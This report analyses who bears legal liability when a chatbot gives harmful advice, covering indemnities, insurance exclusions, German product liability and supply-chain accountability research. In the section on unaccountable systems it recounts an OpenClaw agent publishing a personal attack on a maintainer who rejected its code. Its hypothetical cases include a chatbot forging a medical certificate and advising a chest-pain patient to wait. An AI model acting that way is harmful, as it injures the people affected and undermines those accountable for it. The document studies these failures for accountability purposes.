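A firm that loses in court may try to recover its losses from a supplier under an indemnity. The large AI companies advertise their indemnities, but these concern copyright and other intellectual property. None of the four in the table covers harm to someone who follows a bad answer. The table reflects standard terms from 2025, and a buyer should check the current text.

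| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft, for Azure OpenAI | AWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are intellectual property claims over outputs covered? | Yes, for API and enterprise customers | Yes, for paid business use | Yes | Yes, for Amazon's own generative services, such as Nova |
| Is injury from bad advice covered? | No | No | No | No |
| What if the customer turns off filters? | Cover for the output ends | No specific clause, but claims caused by the customer's changes are excluded | Cover ends; the customer must also take a list of other precautions | Cover ends |
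| Is a model the customer downloads and runs covered? | No; gpt-oss comes "as is" | Anthropic publishes no weights | No | No |

Microsoft's extra precautions included instructions in the system prompt and tests for reproduced material, and customers had to keep records of the tests. A firm that loosened a filter to get rid of false alarms could therefore have lost its protection against copyright claims without its legal department knowing. AWS also excluded infringements that wouldn't have happened without the customer's fine-tuning.

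A firm that self-hosts open weights has no indemnity to lose, because vendors attach indemnities to paid services and the permissive licences exclude liability. A closed model on the customer's premises falls between open weights and a hosted service, since it comes with a commercial contract. It isn't publicly clear whether the usual indemnity covers Claude in an AWS AI Factory, so a buyer should get the answer in writing.

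### Insurers' exclusions

A company's general liability insurance would normally pay if its product injured someone, but American insurers have begun to exclude generative AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many of their policies, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and offences such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI. Of the two narrower exclusions, one applies only to offences such as defamation and the other to harm from products and completed work. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional advisers.

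These exclusions apply whether the model runs in the cloud or on the customer's own servers. Each insurer decides whether to add them, so two firms with the same chatbot can have very different cover, and a firm may first learn of the change from a page attached to its renewal. The forms are American, so a German fund would have to check its own policy.

Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has covered AI models that perform worse than promised. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London for AI errors, including chatbots' mistakes. Such insurers need evidence of how well the system works, and a firm that hosts its own model has to produce most of that evidence itself.

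### The policyholder's claim

In this example, the insurer launched its chatbot in January 2027, so the new product rules apply. The policyholder survives the heart attack but can no longer work.

The policyholder can sue for lost income and, under German law, for pain and suffering. If the policyholder had died, the family could claim funeral costs and lost support. An employer that kept paying wages, or a pension fund that pays a disability pension, takes over the part of the claim that its payments cover and can sue for it.

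The health insurer that paid the hospital costs takes over the claim for them. In this case, the insurer also built the chatbot. It can't sue itself, but it could try to recover the money from the model developer or the guard-model vendor.

| Whom to sue | On what basis | What the claimant must prove | The likely defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer | Product liability, as manufacturer | The chatbot was defective and caused the harm | The answer was information and not a product |
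| Insurer | Careless advice | Fault as well | It tested and filtered with reasonable care |
| Model's developer | Product liability, as component maker | The original weights were defective and made the chatbot defective | It published them non-commercially, or the fine-tuning caused the error |
| Guard-model vendor | Product liability, as component maker | The filter was defective | The insurer chose the categories |
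| Cloud provider | Contract or negligence, if at all | The service failed | The machines worked |

A claim for careless advice would probably fall under Germany's state liability rules, because statutory insurance funds are public bodies. How those rules apply to advice that no employee wrote is unsettled. A product liability claim against the insurer is the better route, because it doesn't require proof of fault and the insurer is liable for defective components as well as its own work.

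The insurer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to defend if a few hundred test questions about chest pain would have revealed it. The insurer could also argue that the policyholder was careless to trust a chatbot about chest pain, and a court may reduce the damages for that. But the insurer offered the chatbot for questions about health cover and trained it on leaflets about illnesses, so the reduction shouldn't be large.

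Causation could be the hardest part to prove. A cardiologist would have to say whether treatment on Friday night would have prevented Sunday's heart attack or made it less severe. Under the directive, once the claimant has proved the defect, a court must presume the causal link if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. The insurer can still rebut this presumption with evidence.

A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the chatbot counted as a medical device because the insurer intended it to judge how urgent symptoms are, and the insurer had skipped the required assessment, the policyholder could rely on this presumption. If the insurer intended the chatbot only as a guide to benefits, the presumption probably wouldn't apply.

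### If nobody kept logs

Once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the insurer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the stored conversation, test results, the guard model's settings and the list of leaflets. If the insurer refuses, the court must presume the chatbot was defective. But the order covers only evidence the insurer has, so never having recorded the conversation doesn't count as refusing to disclose it.

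According to the directive's preamble, a product's lack of legally required logging is a reason to presume it defective. That would help an applicant harmed by a high-risk system, once the AI Act's logging rules apply. It doesn't help the policyholder if the chatbot is an ordinary one, because the Act doesn't require logs for those.

The policyholder would then need other proof of what the chatbot wrote, ideally a screenshot. A relative who read the answer at the time could testify, and the phone might still hold a copy of the chat. The presumptions concern the defect and the causal link, so the policyholder would probably still have to persuade the court that the conversation took place.

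If that succeeds, experts can put the same question to the chatbot a few hundred times. Suppose it advises waiting in 8% of the runs. That result wouldn't prove what it wrote that Friday, but it would make the policyholder's account much more believable and would be good evidence that the product is unsafe. The directive also lets claimants who face excessive technical difficulties show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. However, the experts need the version that was running at the time. If the insurer has since retrained the model and deleted the old copy, they would be testing a different product.

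Missing records can hurt the insurer too. Without them, it can't show that the policyholder described a pulled muscle or that the chatbot gave the emergency number. If it pays and then tries to recover part of the money from the guard-model vendor, it has no record that the answer went through the filter. And if it deletes logs after the family's lawyer has written to it, a German court may count the missing logs against it.

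## Who should be accountable?

As the law stands, the insurer would probably pay for most of the harm from the chest-pain answer. Not everyone agrees that it should. Some writers would make responsibility follow control, others would start with the developer or with the deploying firm, and others would divide the duties among all of them. Three failures of the insurer's chatbot help to compare these positions:

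- Missing refusal. A policyholder asks for a forged doctor's certificate to support a claim, and the chatbot writes one.
- Missing filter. The insurer launches without a guard model to save money, and the chatbot answers an angry policyholder with an ethnic slur that any ordinary filter would have blocked.
- Missed answer. The guard model reads the advice that chest pain can wait until Monday and lets it through.

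### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that whoever controlled a choice should answer for it. The developer controls training, testing and release. The model repository controls what it displays about a model's origin and which security checks it runs on files. The firm that builds the product controls which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need human approval, and what the system logs. Users should answer for deliberate misuse.

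Buytaert compares this with road safety in the United States, where no single rule has to prevent every accident. Car makers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and bars need a licence. In many states, bars can also be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts somebody.

He firmly supports open weights and would normally let developers publish them. He makes an exception for a model that would make mass-casualty harm much easier, because nobody may be able to control it after release. Even then, he thinks a government should block publication only if that would reduce the danger rather than move it to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this point.

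This position has the advantage of never blaming a company for something it couldn't have changed. It handles the missing filter easily, because only the insurer could have installed one. The forged certificate is harder because the insurer controlled the fine-tuning but may not have known that fine-tuning on harmless leaflets can weaken a model's refusals. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who hold that accountability makes sense only if the same party has both knowledge and control at the same time.

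A company can also give up control on purpose. A developer that publishes its weights no longer has to do the filtering and monitoring. Buytaert holds developers accountable for their testing and their decision to publish, but short of catastrophe, he would ask little else of them.

### The developer should answer

Few writers want the developer to answer alone. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, come close in their criticism of the draft AI Act. Under that draft, a customer that put an AI service to a new use could become responsible for how the service's maker had trained and tested it, with no way to check, while the maker would have had no obligations. They thought such rules could shield the companies that build the technology and profit from it. The final Act addresses part of this criticism by placing duties on model providers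 and requiring cooperation under Article 25. Choi's view that the donor of a free model still owes due care supports a narrower version of the same position.

The developer knows its model's training data, test results and known weaknesses. It can also fix a fault once for everyone, whereas the firms deploying the model would each have to find it separately. If the unmodified model forges certificates on request, the developer is the obvious company to ask for an explanation.

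This position fails in the case of the missing filter. The developer didn't know the chatbot existed, and if it had to pay for the slur, the insurer would have saved the price of a filter at the developer's expense, giving other firms a reason to skip filters too. In the case of the missed answer, it isn't clear which developer should be accountable, since one company trained the model that wrote the sentence and another built the guard model that let it through.

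### The deploying firm should answer

Regulators tend to start with the firm that uses the AI. Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, and five student researchers compared UK rules on online platforms and financial services with data protection law and the EU AI Act. They conclude that the regulated firm must be primarily responsible because it runs the service in which the AI acts, even if it can't control everything the AI does.

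In one example, the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

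Holding the insurer accountable is also practical. The policyholder knows the insurer and has probably never heard of the other companies. The insurer chose to have the chatbot answer health questions, can see what people ask and can switch it off the same day. It can also spread the cost of a rare failure over all its members, which matters because even a good guard model misses some harmful answers when nobody has made a mistake.

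The weakness is that the firm may have to answer for risks it couldn't have known about. An insurer should expect requests for forged certificates and can test for them in German. But suppose the developer knew from its tests that the model refuses less reliably in Turkish. The insurer might never think to check, although many of its members speak the language. Reed and colleagues note that companies often keep such knowledge to themselves for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when components from different suppliers interact.

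### Shared duties

Reed and colleagues would keep the deploying firm mainly responsible but also hold suppliers accountable according to their contribution to the risk, their knowledge, their control and their capacity to prevent harm. Microsoft, which funded the research, would benefit from leaving the main responsibility with its customers, but the proposal would also subject it and other suppliers to more regulation.

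Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides responsibility in more detail. It came out of a workshop that the non-profit held with the software platform GitHub in April 2024, and lists 15 safeguards with the companies best placed to provide them. For instance, the model's developer is mainly responsible for filtering the training data, with support from firms that fine-tune the model. The developer is also mainly responsible for safety tests, with help from firms that adapt the model or build applications on it.

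Several parties can combine safeguards against intimate images made without consent. The developer can screen the training data, and both it and anyone who adapts the model can add content filters. Hosting services can remove models tailored to make such images, and an application's maker can add detection and a way for users to report abuse. Partnership on AI also wants policy to address recklessness as well as malice, which fits the insurer's case because it meant no harm.

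The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that how a company releases a system should help determine who has which duties. A developer that publishes weights would have different duties from one that runs its own model.

The table shows whom each position would hold to account.

| Position | Forged certificate | Slur with no filter | Missed chest-pain answer |
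| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Developer if the original model also writes it; otherwise insurer | Insurer | Insurer for the filter's categories; vendor for its accuracy |
| Developer | Developer | Developer | Chat model's developer or guard-model vendor |
| Deploying firm | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Shared | Developer and insurer, each for its own tests | Insurer; developer too if it hid the lack of a filter | Insurer first; vendor if it fell short of what it promised |

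Sharing accountability gives the most sensible answers, but somebody has to work out the shares, and every company has a reason to dispute its own. Most injured people would give up if they had to prove each company's part. To be fair to the policyholder, a system of shared duties needs something like the EU product liability rule that makes each liable company responsible for the full amount of compensation.

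### The accountability horizon

All four positions assume that somebody can find out who did what. Cobbe and colleagues doubt this, based on an analysis of the law and of how AI companies depend on one another, without interviews or measurements. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see its own supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that.

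Risks are hard to assess in advance because doing so requires knowing how one company trained the model and how another uses it, and in many cases nobody knows enough about both. Cobbe and colleagues therefore doubt that risk assessment, on which the AI Act relies, suits such supply chains.

They were writing mainly about hosted services, where the developer can at least look at a customer's account. When customers download the weights, the developer may see only the repository's download count. The insurer knows its cloud provider and its guard-model vendor, but it may not know whose model the vendor started from. Self-hosting does help the insurer in that its test results remain valid until it changes its own copy, while a customer of a hosted service may be unable to test every update.

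Later work has found similar blind spots. *Position is Power*, a 2025 paper on system prompts, notes that each organisation in a chain can add its own standing instructions and sees only those, so an answer can depend on a combination of instructions that nobody has read as a whole. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor record-keeping across companies makes it easy for each to blame another. Even the large map of the industry by Cen and colleagues relies on public documents, which omit private deals, so it would probably miss the contract between an insurer and its guard-model vendor.

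Cobbe and colleagues discuss ways to extend the horizon, such as having AI suppliers check who their customers are, as banks do, or tracing data as it passes between companies. They don't expect an easy solution. Customer checks and misuse monitoring reach only a step or two along the chain.

Another response is strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. According to a review of their paper on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, the involvement of so many parties has already led to calls for it. The deploying firm would be a natural choice to hold liable, since it is the one company the injured person can always see.

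### Why engineers place responsibility elsewhere

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects across four continents. All but one were men.

Software engineers usually divide a large program into modules, self-contained parts that one person can work on without understanding the rest. Widder and Nafus found that their participants thought about harm similarly. They readily agreed that AI could hurt people but thought preventing this was someone else's job, almost always someone elsewhere in the AI supply chain.

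One participant compared his work to making equipment that produces pipe, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. Another built translation demos from ready-made parts and didn't check them for bias, because he expected the next engineer to know about the problem. He believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers kept him away from the users.

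To Widder and Nafus, the translation engineer seemed to be stating what he took to be a fact, not making excuses. Upstream engineers may therefore find it natural to hold the deploying firm accountable, which is a reason to be careful with that position but not to reject it. The insurer's own programmers might just as easily point to the developer's training or the vendor's filter.

Some participants did feel responsible, usually because of something outside the code. One company cancelled a customer's contract after news reports about the customer's unethical use of its software. One team removed parts of a tool that would have made it too easy to turn face detection into face recognition. People who knew their customers also worried more about how those customers used the software.

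Widder and Nafus interviewed a small group before ChatGPT and most of today's AI laws existed. The interviews are good evidence of how modular work shapes people's thinking, but weaker evidence of how companies divide their duties now.

They suggest three ways forward. Companies could keep working in modules but let everyone who handles a model add to its model card. The insurer's programmers, for example, might note that they had fine-tuned the model on leaflets and never tested it on urgent symptoms. Companies could also strengthen the links between them by requiring such documents in contracts and by having customers routinely ask difficult questions. The most radical option is to build software together with the people it affects. One project team they describe met community health workers every week for 19 months to create a patient intake form. Most firms would not accept that pace,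 but a few meetings with nurses would probably have given the insurer's guard model a category for chest pain.

### When nobody can be held to account

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) ask in *No One to Blame* whether accountability is sometimes impossible however hard people try. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI experts, and identified 20 conditions that can leave no one answerable. Some concern the companies involved, such as responsibility spread over a supply chain. Others concern the technology, such as a model whose decisions nobody can trace, or people's attitudes, such as a habit of blaming the machine.

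Nguyen and colleagues turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-looking identity online, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case. OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, and its licence disclaims all liability.

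The paper's title is more pessimistic than its findings. Accountability is impossible only when people try to hold the AI itself responsible, because software can't feel punishment or remorse. A company can fix some of the other obstacles to accountability with ordinary measures, such as assigning responsibility to a named person, but most would require new rules or different incentives, which companies that benefit from the current situation may resist.

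The evidence is limited because the team had collected the interviews for a different project and one person coded all the transcripts. They also chose an extreme case, so the score of 17 is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

The insurer is much easier to hold to account than OpenClaw's unknown operator, because it has a name, an address and a regulator. Two of the questions would still be useful to it, namely whether a specific person answers for harmful outcomes and whether that person has the authority to intervene. If the insurer names its compliance officer but only an outside contractor can switch off the chatbot, the compliance officer is responsible in name only.

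People who build AI often don't know which standards apply to them, a problem that came up in the interviews but in none of the papers. New duties will have little effect on a firm that doesn't know about them.

### Can a small firm carry the duty?

Reed and colleagues observe that the firms adapting a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, although they work closest to where harm occurs. Cobbe and colleagues add that suppliers typically offer small customers a contract they can only accept or refuse. Services such as Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also rely on the customer having staff to read the alerts.

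Suppose a dental practice runs its own chatbot for patients and receives 50 messages a day. With the same guard model and share of harmful messages as the insurer, it would have to review about one flagged message every two days, which is easy. Testing is harder. If a doctor needs five minutes to write and grade each of 300 test questions, the work takes 25 hours for either organization. Spread over a year's messages, that is about five seconds of a doctor's time per message for the practice and about a hundredth of a second for the insurer.

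Small firms struggle mainly with costs that don't shrink with the number of users, such as testing, writing a content policy and negotiating contracts. It would be cheaper for a developer, a vendor or a trade association to do this work once for many firms.

Exempting small firms would be a poor solution, since bad advice about chest pain is just as dangerous from a dentist's chatbot. One researcher told Nguyen and colleagues that start-ups "do not really care" about accountability, because market scrutiny falls mostly on large companies. That is one person's opinion, but an exemption would encourage the attitude. A firm that can't do the safety work even with help can use a hosted service with filters switched on, if its confidentiality rules allow it.

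### Minimum safeguards

Partnership on AI recommends that developers give downstream firms guidance and tools, such as Meta's Llama Guard. A stronger rule could require every model meant for public chatbots to come with a filter that stays on unless the firm deliberately turns it off. Such a filter would probably have stopped the slur, but it wouldn't have caught the chest-pain answer, which fits none of the usual filter categories.

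Fixed lists of safeguards can also turn compliance into ticking boxes. Reed and colleagues make this criticism of the AI Act's detailed requirements, and add that a requirement that suits credit scoring may not suit content moderation. They propose a simpler standard: AI should do at least as well as a human in the same situation. A small firm could understand that without a lawyer. By this standard, the insurer's chatbot should have told the policyholder to call 112, as a trained employee on its telephone line would have done.

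### Standard contracts

British financial regulation shows how rules for customers can change what suppliers offer. Financial firms that outsource important IT work must ensure that the supplier tells them about developments that could affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives auditors access to data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, this led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. A similar rule for health chatbots might lead guard-model vendors to state their catch rates in the contract.

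Contracts work less well for open weights, because the firm usually has no contract with the developer beyond the licence. Suppliers of AI agents are also likely to resist making promises about behaviour they can't predict. The customer also has to know what to ask for, which is difficult for a dental practice. The voluntary template terms that the AI Office may publish under Article 25 could help with this, as could a contract that a dentists' association negotiates for all its members.

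### Audit logs

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a shared way of recording what happens to a model. An audit trail lists events in order, including training runs, test results, new versions and changed settings, together with who approved each step and on what conditions. The trail must also be tamper-evident, meaning nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. Often, each entry stores a code calculated from the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the code stored after it.

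Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which instructions it had, and who had authorised any emergency changes. In many companies this information is spread over several programs and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues have published open-source code that keeps a record of these details as part of ordinary development work, which should help small firms in particular.

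For the insurer, the trail would show which fine-tuned version was answering that Friday and who approved a guard model without a category for urgent symptoms. It would also need to include a log of the conversation to show what the policyholder read. Different companies can keep their own parts of the trail and link them through shared identifiers. A developer could publish its part once, and the insurer could add to it without the developer knowing the insurer exists. An investigator could then trace what happened beyond the accountability horizon, though the horizon itself would remain.

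Firms have a reason not to keep such records. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against the firm, while a firm that hardly monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. The AI Act does not require logging for ordinary chatbots, so the insurer could decide to record nothing. If the law required these records for any chatbot that answers health questions, an insurer without them would be in breach without anyone having to prove what the chatbot wrote.
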